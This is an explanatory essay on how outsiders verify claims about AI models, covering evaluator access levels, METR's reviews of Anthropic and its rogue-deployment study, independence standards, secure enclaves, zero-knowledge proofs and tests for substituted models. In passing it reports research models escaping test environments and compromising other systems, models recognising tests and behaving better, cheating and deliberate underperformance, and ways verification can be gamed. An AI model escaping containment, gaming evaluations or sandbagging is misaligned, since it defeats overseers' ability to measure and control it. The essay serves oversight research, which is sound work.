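The main danger is that refutations can be false. Schaeffer and colleagues cite researchers who reported that a defence against adversarial examples was not robust, then found mistakes in their own experiments and had to revise their claims. A false refutation in a prestigious track could do more damage than one on social media. The track might also attract trivial complaints or campaigns against particular researchers. Schaeffer and colleagues would therefore accept only substantial criticisms, backed by evidence that others can check, and let the original authors take part in the review.

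Even with these safeguards, if the track publishes only successful refutations, critics will have a reason to keep testing until something fails, and readers will not learn which papers survived. Conferences could reduce this risk by accepting a critic's plan before the critic runs the tests, and publishing the outcome either way. The original authors could also benefit, since a strong test that failed to refute their result would be evidence for it.

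Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for their proposal is mostly anecdotal, and several of them wrote refutations of the kind the track would reward. They suggest starting with a pilot. The pilot could record how many accepted refutations later needed correction, which would show whether the reviewers could tell a good refutation from a bad one.

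## Outside evaluators and closed models

Many refutation tests require something only the developer has, such as the training data to search for contamination or the training code to run an ablation. The developer of a closed model keeps these private, along with the weights and the tools its own staff use. Outsiders can still re-measure a released model's scores, and their results have mostly agreed with the developers'. But they can't check how the company trained the model or what its unreleased models do inside the company.

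In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had escaped their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. In the *Science* article *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz credits the companies for reporting this but points out that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened. METR has published an investigation of the OpenAI incident, but outsiders can do such work only when somebody shares the records.

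### What each level of access can settle

A company can give an outside evaluator anything from an ordinary customer account to on-site access. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) therefore propose a classification of access levels in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They note that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time.

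The table lists seven kinds of access, which a company can combine in any way.

| Access | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Whether the service reaches a given score for ordinary customers | What the model can do without its safeguards |
| Early access | Whether the version due for release behaves as the company reports | What earlier versions did inside the company |
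| Version without safeguards | Whether a low score on a dangerous task means inability or refusal | How well the safeguards protect the public version |
| Visible reasoning | Whether the model cheated or held back, if it wrote that down | Anything the model did not write down |
| Logs and internal documents | What the company ran, measured and concluded | Anything that nobody recorded or that the company withheld |
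| Weights | What one exact model does, including inside its network and after further training | What was in the training data, and how staff use the model |
| Staff interviews | Little by themselves, but they show which records exist and how staff interpret them | Whether the answers are true |

Outside evaluators may be unable to complete even tests that need only a model's public interface. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reviewed seven AI companies' policies and noted that companies can restrict a researcher's account and often block the requests that would expose a safety problem.

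Safeguards also make a model look less capable. Suppose a model could correctly answer 60% of a set of questions about dangerous viruses, but refuses 90% of them regardless of difficulty. It will score about 6%. This is a fair measure of what most users can get from the model, but not of what somebody could get after finding a way around the refusals. An evaluator needs the model both with and without safeguards to measure its ability and the safeguards' effect.

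Early access usually means testing the final version shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. A model may do harm while only the company's staff are using it, long before release. The risk also depends on how well the company monitors its models, which a test of the model can't measure. And some models can detect when they are being tested, and may behave better as a result.

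Visible reasoning partly helps with the last problem. When METR tested GPT-5 before its 2025 release, an AI system reviewed the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review revealed many cases of cheating and helped establish that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose.

In August 2026 the nonprofit laboratory Transluce reported that leading models behave slightly differently depending on who the user appears to be, and are more cautious with AI company employees. Its leader, Jacob Steinhardt, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that older models' reasoning sometimes mentioned recognising the person, but newer models' reasoning does not. For this reason, Apollo Research (2026) asks for "white-box" access, which lets evaluators examine what happens inside the network.

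Outside evaluators can get some facts only from the company. When METR tested GPT-5, it gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of the assumptions behind the tests. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the results were not misleading, but METR was still relying on OpenAI's word. In another review, METR (2025) gave Anthropic a similar checklist but could not publish the responses, so readers had to trust both organisations.

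Documents are of limited use to auditors without people to explain them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none. He wants auditors to have access mainly to people.

### What private documents revealed about one claim

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR was also allowed to read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said it "seems plausible" that the true figure was higher, though Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator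 implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

No outside test of the model could have revealed this difference. The public statement may have been true, but it left out how close the estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain Anthropic was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models in question were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

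METR also made its own estimate, described in Bot Mutiny's news report *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

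Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. The estimate also covers improvement from every cause, while Anthropic's statement was about AI's contribution. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Its work shows that the evidence was too uncertain to put the factor firmly above or below 2, so it doesn't refute "not yet by a factor of 2".

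Readers can't examine most of that evidence, so they can't check the independent assessment of the claim for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

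Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

### One evaluation from contract to publication

An earlier METR project shows the whole process. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR designed the exercise, which went through six stages:

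1. METR negotiated agreements with the companies. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) says that it advised METR on their structure and negotiation.
2. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and shared private information about how it used and monitored AI. The assessment covered a single month, from 16 February to 16 March.
3. METR tested the models and combined the results with company information and published research.
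4. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which private information METR could disclose.
5. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft one week before the planned publication date. It made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.
6. METR published the report in May.

METR could release the public report without the companies' approval, which some earlier arrangements had required. The companies could still remove private information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

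Any company could also have left without explanation before approving the release of its information. Four companies completed this exercise, but readers might never have learned of a fifth that left. If companies that expect a bad report can withdraw quietly, the published reports will make the industry look safer than it is. Private variants on Chatbot Arena create a similar problem.

METR acknowledges that companies also influence its work less formally. It depends on good relations with them, and says this affected the terms it offered and how hard it resisted redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that it couldn't solidly defend and that wasn't very relevant to its main question, but it stands by its conclusions.

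Companies have offered different terms since then. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get "employee-like" access. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), the team has six members with company computers and desks, and Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analyses.

In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and the interpretability company Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. METR will set its own priorities, but only within one agreed training run. Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently,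 though Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. The confirmation requirement protects against misunderstandings, but it also gives OpenAI some control over the evidence from interviews.

### The dispute over independence

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, published a standard called AEF-1 in December 2025. It sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. The company under evaluation must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose relevant conflicts of interest. Evaluators complete a checklist on which they state, for instance, whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor.

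Evaluators wrote these rules for themselves. Transluce's *Governance* page says that Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, and METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) says that METR staff contributed to AEF-1.

In September 2026 the Forum added an open letter about evaluators who work inside companies. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five conditions:

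- Evaluators have full editorial control, and their pay does not depend on what they find.
- Each company admits several organisations with different expertise, and lets them report disagreements.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, subject to limited redactions.
- Companies do not retaliate, and evaluators' funding is secure even if their findings are unflattering.
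- Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees.

The third condition allows redactions that protect intellectual property. Anthropic's reason for its redactions would probably qualify, so a company could meet this condition and still show readers little of the evidence.

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman has criticised the Forum in two blog posts. The first, on 28 November 2026, argued that its members have substantial ties to the AI industry through billionaire donors, charitable foundations and staff who move between evaluators and companies. People involved in the Forum responded by pointing him to the AEF-1 standard. His reply on 3 December, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), argues that the standard is full of loopholes.

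His clearest example is the checklist's question about employment, which covers only people who work for both organisations at the same time, not an evaluator who left the company last month or is discussing a job there. The journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman reports that one member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, while METR correctly answered "No" to the employment question. METR disclosed the talks itself, and Bak-Coleman cites its disclosures, but this part of the checklist doesn't require evaluators to disclose such talks.

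AEF-1 also doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling the evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't rule out the assessment. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. He also objects that the standard is too lenient about family, friends and colleagues, lets donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and can't stop the hope of future access from influencing an evaluator.

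He mentions no reply to these specific objections, which he had only just published. Earlier, a commenter on *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* had defended the movement of staff between companies and evaluators. The commenter argued that expertise is rare and that financial regulators hire from banks for the same reason, so critics should point to particular bad decisions instead of associations. But the commenter took the fear of losing access more seriously.

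That fear seems to be the more important problem. None of Bak-Coleman's employment cases shows that a personal tie changed a finding, and METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. METR (2026) concluded in May that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and imprecise staff survey. By contrast, METR itself describes the influence of future access. Even so, a rule about recent and prospective employment would impose little burden, and readers usually cannot tell whether a conflict of interest affected a report.

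Closer access may create conflicts of interest. Chiodo warned Krywko that auditors with a desk and a badge start going for drinks with the staff and find it harder to criticise their new friends. This complicates his view that auditors mainly need access to people. Rotating auditors between companies might help, but they would know each company less well.

### Who should choose and pay the evaluators

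The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes taking the choice of evaluator away from the company being audited. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. Auditors would then have less reason to fear that a harsh report would lose them future work. Because companies choose whether to opt in, one that expects a bad audit might stay out. The proposal also relies on a federal body, though it warns that court decisions have made federal agencies less independent.

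Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading companies pay into a common fund, starting with members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Evaluators would then depend less on any one company, but they would still depend on the industry.

An audit with neutral funding can still address the wrong question. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most important risks or protect companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to get useful results once companies have given evaluators access.

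These organisations do not all address the same problem. The Federation's plan would do most to address conflicts of interest, but even a neutral auditor needs a falsifiable claim to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies rarely make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. She wants the evidence to be public so that researchers can develop such standards. A company reporting a measured result could start now by publishing the number, the test conditions and the tolerance, even if it has to keep the questions secret.

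### Why results on hosted models expire

A hosted model runs on a company's servers, and outsiders reach it over the internet. The company can change the weights, hidden instructions, safeguards or server software without changing the name customers see, so a test result describes the service as it was on the day of the test.

An outsider can sometimes detect such a silent update by asking the same questions again. Suppose an evaluator asks the same 1,000 questions each month. Even if the service stays the same, a few answers will change because of deliberate randomness or rounding, but changes from right to wrong should be as common as changes from wrong to right. If 60 answers change from right to wrong and only 20 from wrong to right, the service has probably changed, because a split at least this uneven would otherwise occur less than once in 100,000 comparisons.

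If an evaluator repeated the same questions and the score changed, they could conclude that the model or the software around it had changed, but not which. An unchanged score would be weaker evidence that nothing had changed, since an update might affect only other kinds of question. Establishing which model gave an answer would take other methods, such as protected hardware. Repeating the questions also gives the company more chances to record them.

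When a company withdraws a model version, nobody outside can repeat the test, as happened with the models used in four of the ICML papers that SAI audited. Results from early access can go out of date even sooner, because the company may never release the version that the evaluator tested. METR's report on rogue deployments covered the companies' internal agents in February and March 2026. METR expected the risk to grow substantially within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise late in the year.

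Some tests must also stay secret, either to keep them out of training data or because they cover dangerous knowledge and might help somebody cause harm. Other evaluators then can't give the same test to the next model. The original evaluator can reduce this problem by sharing the test privately with a second organisation and publishing a digital fingerprint of it. The evaluator's report should at least give the test dates and say how long the company will keep the tested version available.

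### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models itself, with access through a programming interface and other technical means, including source code. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, reported in April that draft rules would extend this access to weights, hosting infrastructure and every level of access the company's own employees have. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on how qualified and independent outside evaluators should be.

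In the United States, developers' main duties come from state laws. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

Such an audit verifies a measured result only if the auditor checks the measurement as well as the company's procedure. Suppose a company's safety framework promises to test every new model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and to delay release if the model succeeds at more than 20% of the tasks. The auditor finds that the company followed this procedure. It ran the test, recorded a score of 12% and had the right manager approve the release. But if a fault in the test harness made successful attacks count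 as failures, the true score might be 35%, and the records would look the same. To verify the 12%, the auditor would have to examine how the harness grades the attacks and then measure the model again.

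## Proving what was run without revealing it

To measure the model again, the auditor would need both the model and the cyberattack tasks. The company may refuse to hand over the weights, because a thief could copy or misuse them. The auditor may refuse to send the tasks to the company's servers, because the tasks could end up in training data. If either side agrees to share, the public still has to trust whoever holds both. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that people often overlook evaluators' need for privacy, although results are hard to trust without it.

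The usual remedy is a contract in which the company promises not to keep the questions. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, point out that questions can still leak into training data by accident. They know of no outside evaluator who has received an unprotected copy of a leading closed model's weights to keep a benchmark secret.

### Running the test in protected hardware

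A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner can't read. The manufacturer builds a unique secret into each chip, and the chip uses this secret to sign messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

A test in an enclave works like this:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on the software that will run the test. Each builds it from the source code and computes the fingerprint it should have.
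2. One of them starts the enclave, usually on a rented cloud computer. As the software loads, each layer computes the fingerprint of the next.
3. The chip signs these fingerprints, which produces the attestation. The attestation also includes a fresh random number from the party requesting it, so nobody can reuse an old one, and a public encryption key that the enclave has just created.
4. Each party checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with the expected ones. If they match, the developer sends the encrypted weights and the evaluator sends the encrypted questions. Only the attested program has the key to decrypt them.
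5. The program gives the model the questions, grades the answers and releases only the score. The enclave then shuts down and destroys the key to its memory.

If someone had added a line of code that copied the questions to a file, the fingerprint would be different and the evaluator would not send the questions.

Sometimes the code is secret too. Trask and colleagues let each party hide parts of its code, as long as a program confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. The list could include a function that adds two tables of numbers, but not one that sends data over the internet.

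Both parties must still trust the chip's manufacturer, and a flaw in any layer of the software could expose their secrets. An attestation of the software also doesn't identify the model, because the enclave receives the weights afterwards as data. A developer could load a more cautious model than the one it sells. To rule this out, the developer could publish a fingerprint of the weights, have the enclave check the loaded weights against it, and run its public service on attested hardware with the same weights.

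Cost used to be a serious obstacle. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype that cost 2.2 times as much as running the same benchmark on an ordinary processor and 21.7 times as much as running it on a GPU. Newer GPUs have this protection built in, and Trask and colleagues put the extra computation at less than 5%.

### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

On 27 August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google DeepMind had tried this method on a closed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They call the method double-blind because the evaluators can't see the weights and Google can't see the questions.

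OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains who did what. OpenMined, a nonprofit, supplied the software that handled each side's code and approvals. Two organisations tested the model:

- AVERI, a research institute for AI evaluation, used unreleased prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts covered subjects such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm, and no model had ever processed them.
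- Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, which tried to get the model to produce content that would be harmful in Singapore.

In a 2024 trial, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute used only public material (the old model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset). In the new pilot, both sides had secrets that could be exposed.

Trask and colleagues, who all work for the partner organisations, report that the system worked on a single H100 GPU. They found that legal agreements and code review were now a bigger obstacle than computing costs. Their paper gives no safety scores, so it is evidence about the method, not about Gemini. In AVERI's test, the model's answers left the enclave, rather than only a score. AVERI decrypted the answers, and its staff graded them.

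The paper discloses three weaknesses. AVERI accepted that it could not inspect everything that handled its prompts, because Google's model relied on private code that would have been too hard to replace. Outsiders can't rebuild the enclave's operating system and get an identical fingerprint, because building it requires private signing keys. Finally, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

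These weaknesses matter more because Google owned both the cloud computers and the model under test. Enclaves are supposed to protect customers from a dishonest cloud company. The pilot gave evaluators much better protection against accidental leaks, but an evaluator who suspected Google of deliberately copying the prompts would still have had to trust it on several points. Running the test on another company's cloud and having an independent service verify the attestation would help.

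Governments are interested in the method too. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announces joint research on evaluations that keep models and benchmarks confidential.

### Proving a score with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it, and it doesn't depend on trusted hardware. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, describe how a company could prove a model's score in this way:

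1. The auditor chooses how to calculate the score and which scores would be acceptable.
2. The company publishes a commitment to the weights, which prevents it from changing them later.
3. The auditor then chooses the questions and sends them to the company.
4. The company runs the model and sends back the score, with a proof that the committed weights produced it.
5. The auditor checks the proof without running the model.

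The auditor learns the score but not the weights or the model's intermediate calculations. The company sees the questions only after it can no longer change this model, but the auditor will need new questions for the next one. An enclave can keep the same questions secret for longer.

It may seem impossible to check a calculation without repeating it. But most of a model's arithmetic consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers, and a simple test can catch a wrong product. Suppose the company says that A × B = C, where each matrix has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Calculating the product the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. The auditor can instead pick a list r of 1,000 random numbers and check whether

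A × (B × r) = C × r

This takes only three million multiplications. Proof systems do such arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime p. If C is wrong and each number in r is equally likely to be any remainder, the test misses the error with probability at most 1/p, which is less than one in a billion when p is about two billion.

In a real proof, the auditor doesn't have the weights. The company combines them with the auditor's random numbers and sends the result, which the auditor uses the commitment to check. The company also mixes in random numbers of its own so that its answers reveal nothing about the weights.

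*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a fast proof system and compares it with others, including Anthropic's FlashProve. The table also includes Liang and colleagues' results and a measurement, from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), of the older system zkLLM.

| System | Model size | What the proof covers | Proving time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
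| zkLLM | 7 billion weights | One run of the model | 388 seconds | Yes |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | The main operations only, for 512 tokens | 131 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | A sequence of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | No |
| Sable | 32 billion | A sequence of 16,384 tokens | 398 seconds | No |
| FlashProve | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 24 passages of 1,024 tokens | About 220 seconds | Yes |

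The times show rapid progress, but they don't rank the systems, which ran on different hardware and proved different things. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds for each token from a model with 7 billion weights. *NanoZK* (2026) describes another way to save time, which is to prove each layer of a model separately so that many computers can work at once.

Developers measured most of these times themselves. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) repeated one prover's test on a small model with 270 million weights and measured 89% of the reported speed.

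Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer as to compute it, and Solberg estimates that proving 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. At that rate, proving one 4,096-token answer to each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond would take a GPU about five hours and cost about $13. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights, so the system suits open-weight models better.

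Proofs also differ in what they cover. FlashProve's default proof confirms only one token, the model's top choice after a given passage. FlashProve can also check a whole reply, but by a looser rule, and a reply that someone has cut short still passes. Sable's proof covers every token and where the model stopped.

Because rounding in ordinary models can vary from run to run, both systems replace the original model with a version that uses only whole numbers and always rounds the same way. Their proofs therefore cover the replacement, not the original. On one collection of text, Sable's version of the 32-billion-weight model had the same top choice as the original at only 86.3% of positions. The effect on test scores can be much smaller. For two other models, scores on a mathematics test and a general knowledge test stayed within 1.7 points of the originals, but that is still more than half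 of the 3-point gain in the imaginary claim about GPQA Diamond. A company that proves a score for the whole-number version should also serve that version to its customers.

### Recomputing a random sample

A checker who has the weights can recompute some of the work. The provider first commits to a record of every step, and the checker then picks steps at random. If a fraction f of the steps is false, one random check misses the problem with probability 1 − f. The chance that k checks find at least one false step is therefore about

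1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 5% of the steps are false and the checker tests 60 at random, the chance of finding at least one false step is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. The chance is about the same whether the record has ten thousand steps or ten billion, which makes sampling attractive for very large computations.

Sampling is much worse at finding rare errors. If only 0.1% of the steps are false, 60 checks have about a 6% chance of finding one, and the checker would need about 3,000 to reach 95%. A single false step can change a result, for instance if it is the step that adds up the score. The checker should always recompute steps like that.

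*Towards Verifiable AI* proposes a method for checkers who don't have the weights. The provider commits to all the model's intermediate values, then reveals only those along one path through the network, together with the weights that connect them. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking takes about 12, while zkLLM takes 388 seconds to make a proof and 2.4 seconds to check it. But each check reveals some of the weights and covers only a tiny part of the calculation, so it could easily miss an isolated false value.

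Rounding is a further problem because it differs between GPUs, so the checker has to allow a tolerance. If the model gives two possible next words scores of 10.00 and 9.99, and rounding can change each score by 0.02, either word could come first in an honest run. The checker therefore has to accept both.

A dishonest provider can then pick whichever word it prefers. If every version of a long answer contains 20 such near-ties, the provider can choose among 2²⁰, or more than a million, acceptable answers. It might choose one that happens to be right, or a shorter one that costs less to produce. More checks won't help, because the f in the formula counts only steps outside the tolerance, and f is zero if the provider always stays within it.

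The checker can avoid this by requiring exact agreement, but then both sides need slower operations with a fixed order and rounding, like Thinking Machines Lab's.

### Testing whether a provider serves the advertised model

Most customers of a hosted model get no attestation, proof or record of intermediate values. They see only the text, so a provider can save money by answering some requests with a cheaper model. Customers may be able to detect this by running a statistical test on many answers, but not from a single answer.

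*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a way to test whether a provider is running the genuine version of an open-weight model. For example, the checker gets one answer to a prompt from the provider and generates 99 more with the genuine model. The checker gives all 100 answers a numerical score and ranks them. If the provider is using the genuine model, its answer is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so its ranks over many prompts should be spread evenly. If too many are near the top or bottom, the provider is probably using a different model or different settings. In an experiment on detecting a compressed version of the model Gemma 2 9B, this test was more sensitive than the others the researchers tried.

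An honest provider may use a different temperature, discourage repetition or add a system prompt. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test designed to ignore such choices. A changed setting tends to make all the answers more likely or all of them less likely under the genuine model, while a substitute model writes individual answers that remain unlikely at any temperature. When other tests had to accept the same range of honest settings, they had no power to detect a provider that used a substitute for 10% of 200 requests.

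The researchers tested their method on 26 honest services, a small sample for estimating how often it would accuse an honest provider. Even if a test cleared all 26, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 11%.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) examines companies that resell access to other companies' models. Its method tries to detect whether a reseller has substituted a different model, identify the substitute, and estimate how many requests it answers. The researchers tested the method in a controlled setting, where they knew the true answers but no reseller was trying to fool them.

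A provider that secretly substitutes another model might try to recognise test prompts and send only those to the genuine one, so test prompts should look like ordinary requests. Closed models are harder to test because outsiders have no copy to compare with. They can compare a reseller's answers with those from the developer's own service, but this won't reveal a substitution by the developer itself.

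### Proving how a model was trained

Some claims concern a model's training, such as which data the developer used. In 2021 researchers proposed a method called proof-of-learning, in which the trainer regularly saves the weights, along with the data and settings for each stage of training. A checker repeats a few stages, starting each from its saved weights, and sees whether the result is close to the next saved weights. Someone who stole only the finished model would not have these records, and inventing them was supposed to take about as much computation as training the model.

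Other researchers then found ways to forge proof-of-learning records with less computation. The checker has to accept small differences caused by rounding, and an attacker can exploit this tolerance to construct a record of training that never happened. Proof-of-learning can still help an honest developer document its work, but it offers weak protection against somebody determined to cheat. It also requires the developer to show the checker at least some of the training data.

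Zero-knowledge proofs can keep the data private, but proving every step of training is very slow. Liang and colleagues cite a system that takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step for VGG-11, an old image classifier. At that speed, 10,000 steps would take more than three months.

Although its name includes "proof of training", their system avoids this overhead by proving only the finished model's score. The score can show that the model meets a standard on questions chosen after the company committed to the weights, but it can't show how the model became that good or that the company left certain data out of training.

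### Accurate proof of a misleading score

In the earlier cyberattack example, an enclave would attest that the faulty harness ran exactly as written, and a zero-knowledge proof would confirm the arithmetic behind its score of 12%, but neither would show that the grading was wrong.

A sound harness can also run a test that is a poor measure of real use. MLCommons cautions that AILuminate's prompts are artificial, and that results can differ considerably from a model's actual behaviour because of the choice of prompts and errors in automatic grading. A double-blind test can show that Gemini had not seen the prompts, but it doesn't make them more like real users' requests.

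A company could also run thirty attested tests and publish only the best result. *Attestable Audits* proposes publishing results in a public registry, but this would solve the problem only if the company had to register every test before it knew the score.

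## Checking a model's output directly

A benchmark score is a claim about a model, so checking it involves the model, the harness and the people who run them. Some outputs can be checked without any of these. If a model outputs 8,051 = 83 × 97, anyone can check this by multiplying. The result doesn't depend on which model produced the factors, what prompt it had or how honest its developer is. In July 2026 an output of this kind settled a famous mathematical question.

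### A counterexample that fits on a page

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. It said that if such a map can be reversed near every point, it can be reversed everywhere. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, explains an example, found with Anthropic's model Fable, that disproves the conjecture for three or more variables. The map takes (x, y, z) to (A, B, C), where

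A = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

B = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

C = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Two calculations confirm the counterexample. The first shows that different inputs give the same output.

| Input (x, y, z) | Output (A, B, C) |
|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | (−1/4, 0, 0) |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | (−1/4, 0, 0) |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | (−1/4, 0, 0) |

For the second input, 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2, so

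A = (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

B = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

C = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

Nobody could tell from the output which of the three inputs produced it, so the map can't be reversed everywhere.

The second calculation shows that the map can be reversed near every point. This is true if its Jacobian determinant is never zero. The determinant combines the nine rates at which A, B and C change with x, y and z, and measures how much the map stretches or shrinks a tiny volume. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, list all nine rates. A substitution makes the calculation short enough to do by hand:

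1. When x is not zero, let s = 1/x and t = y + 1/x. The first two outputs become A = t² + st − Ct³ and B = 4t + 2s − 3Ct².
2. Treat s, t and C as the inputs. As s increases, A changes at the rate t and B at the rate 2. As t increases, A changes at the rate 2t + s − 3Ct² and B at the rate 4 − 6Ct. The determinant of this step is t(4 − 6Ct) − 2(2t + s − 3Ct²), which simplifies to −2s.
3. The step from (x, y, z) to (s, t, C) has the determinant (−1/x²) × 1 × (−x³) = x.
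4. The determinants of successive steps multiply, so the whole map has the determinant −2s × x = −2.
5. The determinant is a polynomial in x, y and z. If it equals −2 whenever x is not zero, it must also equal −2 when x is zero.

A reader can test the first step by substituting any numbers for x, y and z. For instance, when x = y = z = 1, C is −2, and both versions of the formulas give A = 22 and B = 34.

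Finding the map was much harder than checking it. A determinant of this kind could have more than 1,300 terms besides the constant, and all of them have to cancel. Tao thinks a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find such a map.

Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced the map on 20 July, and Ramos and colleagues note that independent verifications appeared the same day. The calculations don't show how much of the work Fable did, and outsiders would need the transcript to judge that. Alpöge credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question.

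### How Lean checks a proof

Most theorems can't be settled by one example because they cover infinitely many cases. Their proofs can also be very long. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, a proof about the equations of fluid flow, is well over 100 pages long, so OpenAI also released it in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

Lean treats a statement as a type of object, and a proof as an object of that type. A very small example looks like this:

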